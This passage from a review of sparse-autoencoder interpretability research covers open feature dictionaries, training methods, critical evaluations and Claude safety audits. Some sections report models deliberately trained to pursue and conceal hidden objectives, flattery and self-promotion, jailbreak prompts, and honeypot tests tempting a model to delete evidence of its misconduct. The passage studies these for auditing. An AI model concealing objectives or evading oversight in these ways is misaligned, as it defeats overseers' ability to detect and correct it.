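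Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, offered steering of Llama 3.3 70B through an online service in December 2024. It believed this was the most capable openly available model with such tools at the time (Goodfire, 2024). The following month it released the underlying dictionary, along with one for Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes Anthropic's April 2024 update as the starting point for the design. Each dictionary covers a single layer. Goodfire trained the 8B dictionary on the same real chatbot conversations it had used for an earlier dictionary. Anthropic had not trained its Sonnet dictionaries on such data.

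In April 2025, Goodfire released two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It trained one on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. According to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, these were the first public dictionaries for any model of that size, and training them required a custom system for running R1. Goodfire also published databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature, because most independent researchers would struggle to run R1.

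Google DeepMind followed with Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope*, which covers every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters. The team used OpenAI's method for reviving dead features, which left a negligible number of them in almost all of its dictionaries.

| Date | Builder | Model | Features per dictionary |
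|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-2 Small | 2,048 to at least 131,072 in the experiments |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 family | Mostly 16,000 to 256,000 |
| October 2024 | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 and 131,072 |
| January 2025 | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | 65,536 |
| January 2025 | Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | Not given in the announcement |
| April 2025 | Goodfire | DeepSeek R1 (671B) | Not given in the announcement |
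| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 family | Mostly 16,000 to 256,000 |
| May 2026 | Alibaba | Seven Qwen models, up to 35B | 32,768 to 131,072 |

None of these dictionaries is close in size to Anthropic's largest. Qwen-Scope's 544 dictionaries have about 37 million features in total, only slightly more than the 33.5 million in the largest Sonnet dictionary, which covers a single layer. The open collections mostly spread their features across many layers, which helps researchers follow how a model's representations change between layers. But a small dictionary is more likely to miss rare concepts, and even a very large one lacked features for some London boroughs.

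The required compute largely explains the difference. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a dictionary with 33.5 million features would have

2 × 4,096 × 33.5 million ≈ 275 billion

parameters, about 34 times as many as the model itself. Goodfire's dictionary for this model has about 0.5 billion.

Individuals can train small dictionaries. Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* describes one with 16,384 features for the MLP output of a middle layer. Collecting 50 million tokens of activations and training the autoencoder took about four hours on one consumer graphics card. Researchers at Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology (He et al.) used 14 data-centre cards to train autoencoders for three Qwen models on 5 to 9 billion tokens each.

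Researchers can also reuse a public dictionary. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and trained its own only for toy models with eight layers.

### JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders

Gemma Scope uses an activation function called JumpReLU, which leaves a value *z* unchanged if *z* is above a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature has its own threshold, learned during training.

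An ordinary ReLU can also set weak matches to zero, but only by lowering all the others. Suppose two features have matches of 0.4 and 2. A ReLU autoencoder can remove the weaker one by subtracting 0.5 from both, which leaves 0 and 1.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 also removes the weaker one but leaves the stronger at 2. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU also lets the number of active features vary from one token to the next.

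The loss penalizes the number of active features instead of their total strength:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (number of active features)

For a single feature of true strength *g*, keeping it at full strength adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds *g*². It is therefore best to keep the feature at full strength whenever *g*² is greater than λ. In the earlier example, where *g* was 2 and λ was 1, the L1 penalty reduced the feature to 1.5. Here the feature stays at 2, because keeping it adds 1 to the loss and dropping it adds 4.

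Because this number changes in jumps, training relies on an approximate gradient for activations very close to the threshold.

A Google DeepMind team developed this training method and the gated design, but the function is older. Gao and colleagues trace it to a 2014 paper that called it TRec and a 2019 paper that called it JumpReLU. Glen Taggart also proposed it for sparse autoencoders in 2024, calling it ProLU.

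Matryoshka autoencoders address feature absorption, in which a specialized feature in a large dictionary activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. This may have happened in Anthropic's 2023 dictionary, where the main Arabic feature sometimes missed the prefix "al-" and another Arabic feature activated on it. Someone using the main feature to detect Arabic would miss that text.

A Matryoshka autoencoder arranges its features in nested groups and has to reconstruct the activation with each group separately. The reconstruction part of the loss is

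‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − â‖²,

where â₁ uses only the smallest group, â₂ uses the next larger one, and the last term uses the whole dictionary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), the groups contain an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the features. With 65,536 features, the smallest group would have 8,192.

If the smallest group contains the broad Arabic feature but not the "al-" feature, it has to reconstruct "al-" without the more specific feature. This encourages the broad feature to stay active on "al-". The larger groups can still add detail.

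Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda presented the method at a machine-learning conference in 2025. Most of them were independent researchers, but Nanda worked at Google DeepMind.

### Matching the Sonnet findings

Steering was the quickest result to reproduce. On 25 September 2024, four months after the Sonnet paper, Goodfire released an interface that let people change the features of Llama 3 8B. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how Goodfire trained the dictionary. Steering for Llama 3.3 70B followed three months later. The company tested its steering with behaviours such as talking like a pirate or sounding anxious. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model, rate the responses from 0 to 10, which did not require access to Claude's activations.

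In April 2025, 11 months after the Sonnet result, Goodfire found a division feature in R1 that closely resembled Sonnet's addition feature, which had made Sonnet add two numbers when it should have multiplied them. When Goodfire asked R1 for 1024 times 2, strengthening the division feature made the model divide instead.

Steering worked differently in R1. It failed if Goodfire applied it from the first word of the model's reasoning, but it worked if they started after an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". R1 starts nearly all its English reasoning with "Okay", and the researchers suspected that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt.

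Very strong steering sometimes made R1 return to its normal behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire's researchers suspected that reasoning models detect when something has gone wrong and correct it. They had not tested this systematically. If they are right, it may be harder to use steering to suppress behaviours such as dishonesty in these models.

He and colleagues showed that steering can also be imprecise. They used one refused hacking request to find a refusal feature, then strengthened it in an open model with 4 billion parameters. On one test set, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 68.5% to 95%, but refusals of safe requests rose from 3.2% to 51.6%. They counted any response containing a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal, so the exact figures are uncertain.

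The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on text in many languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite several 2025 studies of related questions in open models, including one that compared linguistic features in English and Chinese. They warn that similar directions for two languages do not prove that a feature has the same function in both. A closer parallel to the Golden Gate Bridge finding appeared in May 2026, when the *Qwen-Scope* team examined toxic features shared across languages and tested whether those found in English also worked in other languages.

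The match for Sonnet's code-error feature is looser. Goodfire's R1 dictionary has features for backtracking, in which the model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. These features are related to recognizing mistakes, but they may not respond to errors in code.

Sonnet also had features for deception and secrecy. Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features, had a collection by Andy Arditi on "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models by June 2026. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, went further and searched for hidden objectives that they had planted themselves. Their method has three main steps:

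1. Train one dictionary of 65,536 features on four open models together, with a separate decoder for each model.
2. Keep these features fixed and fit a new decoder for a fifth model, the one under investigation.
3. Train another dictionary on whatever the shared features fail to reconstruct in the fifth model.

The last dictionary should contain whatever is unusual about the model under investigation. Wu and Che had secretly trained versions of Mistral and Qwen models to promote, for example, a fictional dessert brand. In all six test runs, the highest-ranked feature in the last dictionary corresponded to the planted objective. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained only on the Mistral model did not find the objective. Turning off the planted behaviour while the models ran reduced its rate to zero and did not affect the matched controls.

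This is a stronger test than finding a feature related to lying, because the researchers knew what the model was hiding. However, an objective added by a small amount of extra training may be easier to find than deception that develops during ordinary training.

| Sonnet finding | Comparable result on an open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Llama 3 8B, September 2024 | 4 months |
| Changing an arithmetic operation | DeepSeek R1, April 2025 | 11 months |
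| Recognizing code errors | Backtracking in DeepSeek R1, April 2025 (loose match) | 11 months |
| Features shared across languages | Toxic features in Qwen models, May 2026 | 24 months |
| Deception and secrecy | Planted objectives in Mistral and Qwen models, 2026 | About 2 years |

These delays are upper limits, because earlier examples may exist. Some also reflect what researchers chose to study. Gemma Scope was public by August 2024, and anyone could have searched it for features related to code errors or deception.

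Open models also let researchers compare activations across models from different developers. Wu and Che worked with five models from five developers. Anthropic's researchers can read Claude's activations, but not those of GPT-4 or the closed Gemini models.

### Developers behind the open resources

Many of these resources came from the companies that had built the models. Google built both Gemma Scope collections and Alibaba built Qwen-Scope. All three used proprietary training data, according to He and colleagues, so outsiders can use the dictionaries but cannot reproduce them exactly. Llama Scope, by contrast, came from a university and used a public collection of text.

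Goodfire is independent of the developers whose models it studied, but it has ties to Anthropic. Anthropic was among the investors in the $50 million funding round that Goodfire announced in April 2025, and Goodfire started from a design that Anthropic had published. The developers therefore helped outsiders with methods, dictionaries and money, though they did not open their best closed models.

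All of this work depended on someone releasing weights, often with conditions. Goodfire requires anyone who uses its *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* dictionary to accept Meta's licence for Llama 3.3. Even so, downloaded weights are a more reliable resource for researchers than an online service. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated its steering interface and the service behind it, but people who had downloaded the Llama dictionaries could keep using them.

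### The largest open models

Open-weight models have grown faster than the public dictionaries for them. In February 2026, Goodfire described collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire also steered the model while it was reasoning. In June, Goodfire's public collection still had no dictionary for the model.

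A later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best open-weight model in early December 2026. Raschka (2026) notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that it keeps 69 of K3's attention layers and replaces the other 24 with a different type, so it is probably about the same size.

Neither model appears to have a public dictionary. The largest model with one seems to be DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025 and about a quarter of K3's size. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. Most outsiders can download such a model but cannot afford to run it, let alone train a large dictionary on its activations.

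## 2025 and 2026: tests of what the features are worth

In autumn 2023, the two teams used nearly the same autoencoder and versions of the same automated scoring procedure, so a flaw in either could have misled both. From 2025, other researchers tested for such flaws on open-weight models, often using the public dictionaries in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Some examined whether the features reflect anything the model has learned, and others whether the features improve on simpler methods for practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

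### Features of untrained transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a good measure of learned features should give it a low score. At the University of Bristol, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of each ordinary model and of four altered versions:

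- a model with random numbers in every weight matrix, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained token matrices left in place
- the model as EleutherAI had initialized it, before any training
- the trained model with random noise in place of each token's initial vector

The noise version was a control. In it, a word gets a different vector each time it occurs, so no feature can track the word and the scores should be no better than chance.

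For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features. Given texts with some tokens marked, it then judged from each description whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. The Pythia-70M result gives some support to the 2023 Pythia study, which took its scores from that model, although it used a different autoencoder and scoring procedure.

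Heap and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 control with shuffled weights as a case where the scores did separate a random model from a trained one, but the scores for activations did not.

A random network can produce clear features because it preserves structure that is already in the text. Suppose a layer multiplies every activation by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), which nobody has trained. The three directions from the earlier example become:

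| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Academic citations | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| HTTP requests | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Korean text | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−2, −0.8) |

An HTTP request at strength 2 now gives (−0.8, 1.6), twice the new HTTP direction. The features point in new directions but are as sparse as before, so an autoencoder can still find them. Experiments on artificial data and word vectors suggested that random networks may even make their inputs sparser, though Heap and colleagues did not settle which effect matters more in a transformer.

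The features did differ. In every layer of the random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens, such as "papers" or "Fest". In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. One feature of the trained Pythia-6.9B responded to phrases about economic development. The average score doesn't reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is very easy to describe.

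The study covered one family of models and one collection of text. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of transformers trained on chess, where autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Their own result is about the score, which is not enough by itself to show that a feature reflects something the model learned. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained language model than in a random one.

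### Different seeds, different features

If a model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose at EleutherAI found that only 30% of features were shared for a layer of Llama 3 8B, but they used a strict definition of "shared". They matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

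By this definition, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. The autoencoders that produced them were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained nine such autoencoders and found that about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

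Some of the unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages. A single training run can therefore miss features that researchers would want.

Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which weakens the hope that larger dictionaries will reveal the true set of features. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older L1 design, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. The agreement Anthropic found between its two one-layer models in 2023 is not directly comparable, because that team matched features by their activations.

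Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope. Another team had reported that features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 matched well. Some of that agreement may come from the autoencoders' shared starting weights.

Two dictionaries can share few features and still capture some of the same structure. Suppose a model represents the months of the year as points on a circle in a plane. One autoencoder might cover the plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The highest cosine similarity between a direction from one and a direction from the other is cos 60°, or 0.5, so no feature counts as shared although both dictionaries describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October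 2026) added that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee that the same features will recur.

### Repeatability and truth

The 2023 papers supported two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model yields features that are easier to describe than neurons. Both teams found this, and later groups have found it many times. The second is that these features are the units the model computes with. The agreement between the teams is much weaker evidence for this claim, because the procedure they shared can also produce describable features from an untrained network.

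Suppose high scores appear 90% of the time when features reflect what a model has learned, and 60% of the time when they reflect only the text. One high score then multiplies the odds in favour of learned features by 1.5. A second high score would raise the factor to 2.25 if its errors were independent of the first's, but would leave it close to 1.5 if both scores had the same flaw.

Both teams also changed features and observed the effect on the output, and a flaw in the scoring cannot explain those results. Even so, an edit can work by a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues, in their survey, illustrate this with a layer of three numbers whose output is the sum of the second and third:

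| | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Input B after copying one direction from A | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The model normally uses the third number, but the edit copies the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, which leaves that number unchanged. The edit takes its signal from the first number, which the model ignores, and writes it into the second, which is normally inactive. This makes the model produce A's output on input B, so the direction looks like the cause of the difference even though the model does not normally use it.

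There is now better evidence that models use at least some features. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) of Peking University worked out from the weights alone which tokens each feature should make more likely. They looked for features whose top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and clearly stood out from the rest. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B met these criteria, though the share depends on thresholds the researchers chose partly by inspection.

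They then removed such features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, 100 per layer, on the texts that activated them most. For comparison, they removed other features of matched strength that were active at the same position. The selected feature had the larger effect on the score of its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change in that score was between 0.8 and 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. This confirms a prediction made from the weights before the model ran, so it does not depend on the automated scores. The test gives little information about the features that failed the thresholds, some of which may direct attention between tokens instead of promoting particular words.

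### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. If an autoencoder separates activations into meaningful features, a probe that uses a few of those features should need less data and be less easily misled by irrelevant patterns. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets. Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT, and their co-authors included Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind.

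The researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and passed the last token's activation through a Gemma Scope autoencoder. They picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then trained a probe on those features. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw activations using five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a practitioner would do better with sparse autoencoder probes among the available methods. Their imagined practitioner picks the best method for each dataset using validation data and only then looks at the test data. This avoids overstating how good the probes are, which happens when a researcher tries many of them and reports the best test result.

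With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by reducing the training data to as few as two examples or making one class rare. Adding the autoencoder probes still did not meaningfully improve performance. An autoencoder probe also had no advantage over logistic regression when the two were compared directly on data with some wrong labels.

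Autoencoder probes also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had worked in many languages, but that was one chosen feature in a much larger model.

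These findings seemed to conflict with an October 2024 report in which Bricken and other Anthropic researchers found that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. For the autoencoder probe, they took each feature's highest activation across all tokens in the text. For the ordinary probe, they took the highest value of each coordinate of the residual stream in the same way. This is a weak baseline because a single coordinate usually has no meaning.

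Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger one that learns which tokens to pay attention to. With xₜ for the activation at token *t*, it computes

score = Σₜ wₜ(v · xₜ),

where the weights wₜ add up to 1 and depend on how well each xₜ matches a learned direction. They tried the whole-text versions on 60 of the datasets:

| Autoencoder probe | Competing probes | Share of datasets where the autoencoder won |
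|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of the two | 8.7% |

More than half of the autoencoders' apparent advantage disappeared once the competing methods could also use the whole text. Anthropic's result came from a single dataset, which may be one of the few that favour autoencoders. The outside researchers could not check this because they did not have the dataset.

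### Google DeepMind's reassessment

A second probing study, reported in March 2025, came from the Google DeepMind team that had built Gemma Scope. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

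An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 features did well on prompts like those it was trained on but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks.

The team considered whether its autoencoders might be the problem, because their training data had included no real replies from the chat model. Further training on real conversations closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder was discarding relevant information. These results don't establish whether the model has a distinct feature for harmful intent, because the linear probe may have combined many smaller clues.

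The features did help the team find flaws in its data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. The team corrected these flaws before comparing the methods. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the formatting differences.

Smith and colleagues gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders because of this result and negative results from other groups. They said this result alone would not have changed their plans. They thought the field had probably invested too much in the method, though they expected it to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. They argued that if autoencoders were a large step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where the method beats simple alternatives.

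In December, Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had made a broader change, giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models in favour of work it could test on current models and connect to specific safety problems. Google DeepMind still kept working on sparse autoencoders and released Gemma Scope 2 the same month.

### AxBench and steering

Anthropic's 2024 comparison of feature steering with simpler vectors included only cases where clamping a feature was already known to work. Wu, Arora and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, made a broader comparison in *AxBench* (2025). They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the automated descriptions of Gemma Scope's features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

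GPT-4o mini wrote training texts for each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. Each method then steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

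S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero for any one of them makes the overall score zero. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question therefore scores zero.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, and did worse than simple vectors of the kind Anthropic had used for comparison. Those vectors were also better at detecting concepts in a test that included words with a second, unrelated meaning.

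*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), from the Technical University of Denmark, partly rebuts *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure instead of relying on the existing descriptions, and steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, on the same benchmark. Much of the poor result in *AxBench* therefore seems to come from how Wu and colleagues selected the features, and the dictionaries contained better directions than the descriptions suggested.

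The work of Liu and Deng offers a likely explanation. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many features responded to particular input tokens, but almost none clearly promoted particular output tokens. A description based on the texts that activate such a feature can be correct but a poor guide to steering. However, supervised selection requires labelled examples, and someone who has those can also train a simple vector without a dictionary.

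Steering results also vary with the set-up. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark that tested whether steering could make Llama 3.1 8B give relevant answers in a chosen language. Simple vectors from the residual stream scored 84.5, while vectors built from autoencoder features scored 42.3. Autoencoders were not available for every layer, so the two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In another study of sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, the same intervention improved the result by 37 points with one prompt wording and by 3 with another.

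### Would better autoencoders change the results?

Most of these tests used designs from 2024, so newer autoencoders might do better. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by comparing eight designs on Gemma 2 2B, from Anthropic's original of October 2023 to a Matryoshka autoencoder of December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. The change from L1 to TopK had reduced stability across seeds.

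Changes to the training data have had some success. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the language model (*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, 2026). This breaks up words that usually occur together, which are a cause of feature absorption. On the eight datasets that Kantamneni's team used to test changes in the text, the average probing score rose by 1.5% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B. Probes on the raw activations still scored higher, even though the autoencoders had the newer Matryoshka design.

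The negative results therefore depend partly on which autoencoders researchers used and how they chose features from them, but no newer design has reversed the probing results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the probing researchers accept that a future form of the method may prove useful, but they distinguish this from the belief that current autoencoders already work well.

### Known and unknown concepts

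*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the strength of sparse autoencoders lies in finding concepts nobody has named yet, rather than in probing and steering, which start with a known concept. When researchers know the concept and have examples of it, they can train a supervised method to target it directly, whereas an autoencoder helps only if it happens to have learned that concept. But nobody can collect examples of a concept they haven't thought of, so the method has to find the concept itself. This is the case, for instance, when an auditor wants to know which unexpected properties of a job application affect a model's decision.

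The probing study contains two small tests of this argument. In a dataset for telling human text from ChatGPT's, the researchers noticed that one of the best features responded mainly to full stops. This led them to find an error in the data: the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar did not match many of the labels. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them.

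Ordinary probes could have exposed both problems. A probe trained on the first dataset was most active on punctuation in other text, and a probe trained on the second flagged similar mislabelled sentences. But on the sentences with wrong labels, the single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe, which had learned from those labels. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction for each set of labels, whereas a dictionary can point to several separate causes.

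These examples support the distinction in *Position*, but less strongly than its argument suggests, because in both cases someone had already labelled the data. Wu and Che's search for planted objectives is a better example, since their method had no labelled examples of the hidden behaviour.

Autoencoders have also outperformed other methods in some comparisons on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which removing features was the better way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues consider the task somewhat contrived and the concept simple enough for an autoencoder to capture easily.

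### The position in October 2026

Lamsiyah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg, whose survey covers work up to 12 October 2026, argue that many of the disagreements come from treating different claims as one. They separate four:

- **Recoverability:** the autoencoder finds the structure that produced the data, which researchers can check directly only on artificial data.
- **Interpretability:** a description correctly predicts when a feature is active or what it does, including on difficult counterexamples.
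- **Faithfulness:** an explanation identifies a computation that the unmodified model performs.
- **Usefulness:** the features help with a particular task, compared with good alternatives.

A feature can meet one of these standards and fail another. It might steer a model well even though its description is wrong, or have an accurate description but no effect on the output. Even for a single property, how the features should be used depends on the goal. In one study, removing the features for a text's language improved search across languages, while the steering benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B required the opposite.

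The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned supervised probe to detect a known property, and testing simple directions before training a dictionary to control a model's output. According to the survey, the case for autoencoders is stronger when researchers want to discover something or ask many questions with the same features. The evidence supports this role, which is narrower than the original hope in 2022 of a complete list of a model's features.

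### Who did the checking

| Test | Main team | Models | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformers | University of Bristol | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Trained by the team |
| Different seeds | EleutherAI | Mainly Pythia-160M and Llama 3 8B | Trained by the team |
| Effects predicted from weights | Peking University | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Existing dictionaries |
| Probing on 113 datasets | MIT, with Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope |
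| Harmful requests | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, with further training |
| Steering | Stanford University | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma Scope |

All of these tests used open-weight models, including Google DeepMind's test, although the company also had access to its closed Gemini models. The researchers who ran the random-transformer test had to replace a model's weights, so they needed access to them, and one version used a checkpoint that EleutherAI had saved before training began. None of the tests required a dictionary with millions of features for a production model.

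Outsiders contributed more to checking the 2023 result than to scaling it up, which required large amounts of compute and engineering. Checking mostly required strong baselines, many datasets and a willingness to publish disappointing results. The checking still depended on companies. Three of the six tests used dictionaries that Google had built, and Google's own team published one of the most influential negative results.

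The tests provide less evidence about the dictionaries for Claude, which are larger and come from a more capable model. Only Anthropic can randomize Sonnet's weights, retrain its autoencoder with another seed, or compare its features with a probe on the raw activations.

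## 2025 and 2026: features in the safety testing of Claude models

Most of the public evidence since 2024 about features in Claude comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that it publishes with new models. Anthropic began including sparse autoencoder results in them in September 2025, having already practised on a model in which its researchers had planted a flaw.

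### The auditing exercise of March 2025

Marks and colleagues (2025) describe this exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted flaw concerned reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a response and guide much of a chatbot's training. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and conceal this aim. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

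Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the responses, and did not discover the aim.

This result favours inside access, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoder contributed, because every successful team also had the training data. An auditor can use an autoencoder to find a suspicious feature, then look for the training documents that activate it. But the documents in this exercise described the reward models' errors in plain English, so an ordinary text search could find them too. An aim that develops by accident probably has no documents explaining it. An autoencoder might be more useful in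 that case, but the exercise provides little evidence about this.

### Open versions of the exercise

Anthropic did not release the original model. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published a substitute based on Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They report that methods from the exercise had informed Anthropic's later audits of production models. Goodfire's public dictionary covers the same Llama model, so outsiders can repeat much of the investigation, although the substitute's extra training may have changed some features.

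*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattery and self-promotion. Anthropic trained all the models not to confess to these behaviours. It released the models with an AI agent that investigates them and code for scoring the agent's answers.

In this work, a tool could reveal relevant evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes used the tool too little, failed to separate signal from noise or did not turn the evidence into a correct hypothesis. This matters for any audit that uses features, because a dictionary with the right feature is not enough if the auditor doesn't recognise the feature's importance.

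Wu and Che, who had used a shared dictionary to find planted objectives in open models, also used it to find features in Qwen 2.5 that nobody had planted and that their four reference models did not explain well. These features were active on text that justified emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and limits on individual rights for the sake of order. Steering them changed how often the model framed political questions in this way but did not affect its responses to 100 unrelated prompts. The result depends on the four reference models, and a different group might make other features stand out.

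### Claude Sonnet 4.5: what changed during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a pre-release audit of the model's internal activity, which the company believed was the first for a leading language model. Anthropic's researchers worried that increasingly capable models might develop subtle faults that behavioural tests would miss.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the autoencoder worked about equally well on other saved versions. Then they ran an early version and the final model on the same texts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.

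Several of the texts were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, for example, it could delete evidence of its own misconduct. Four of the features that had become more active on such tests seemed to be related:

- fake or suspicious content
- fictional content
- machine-generated text
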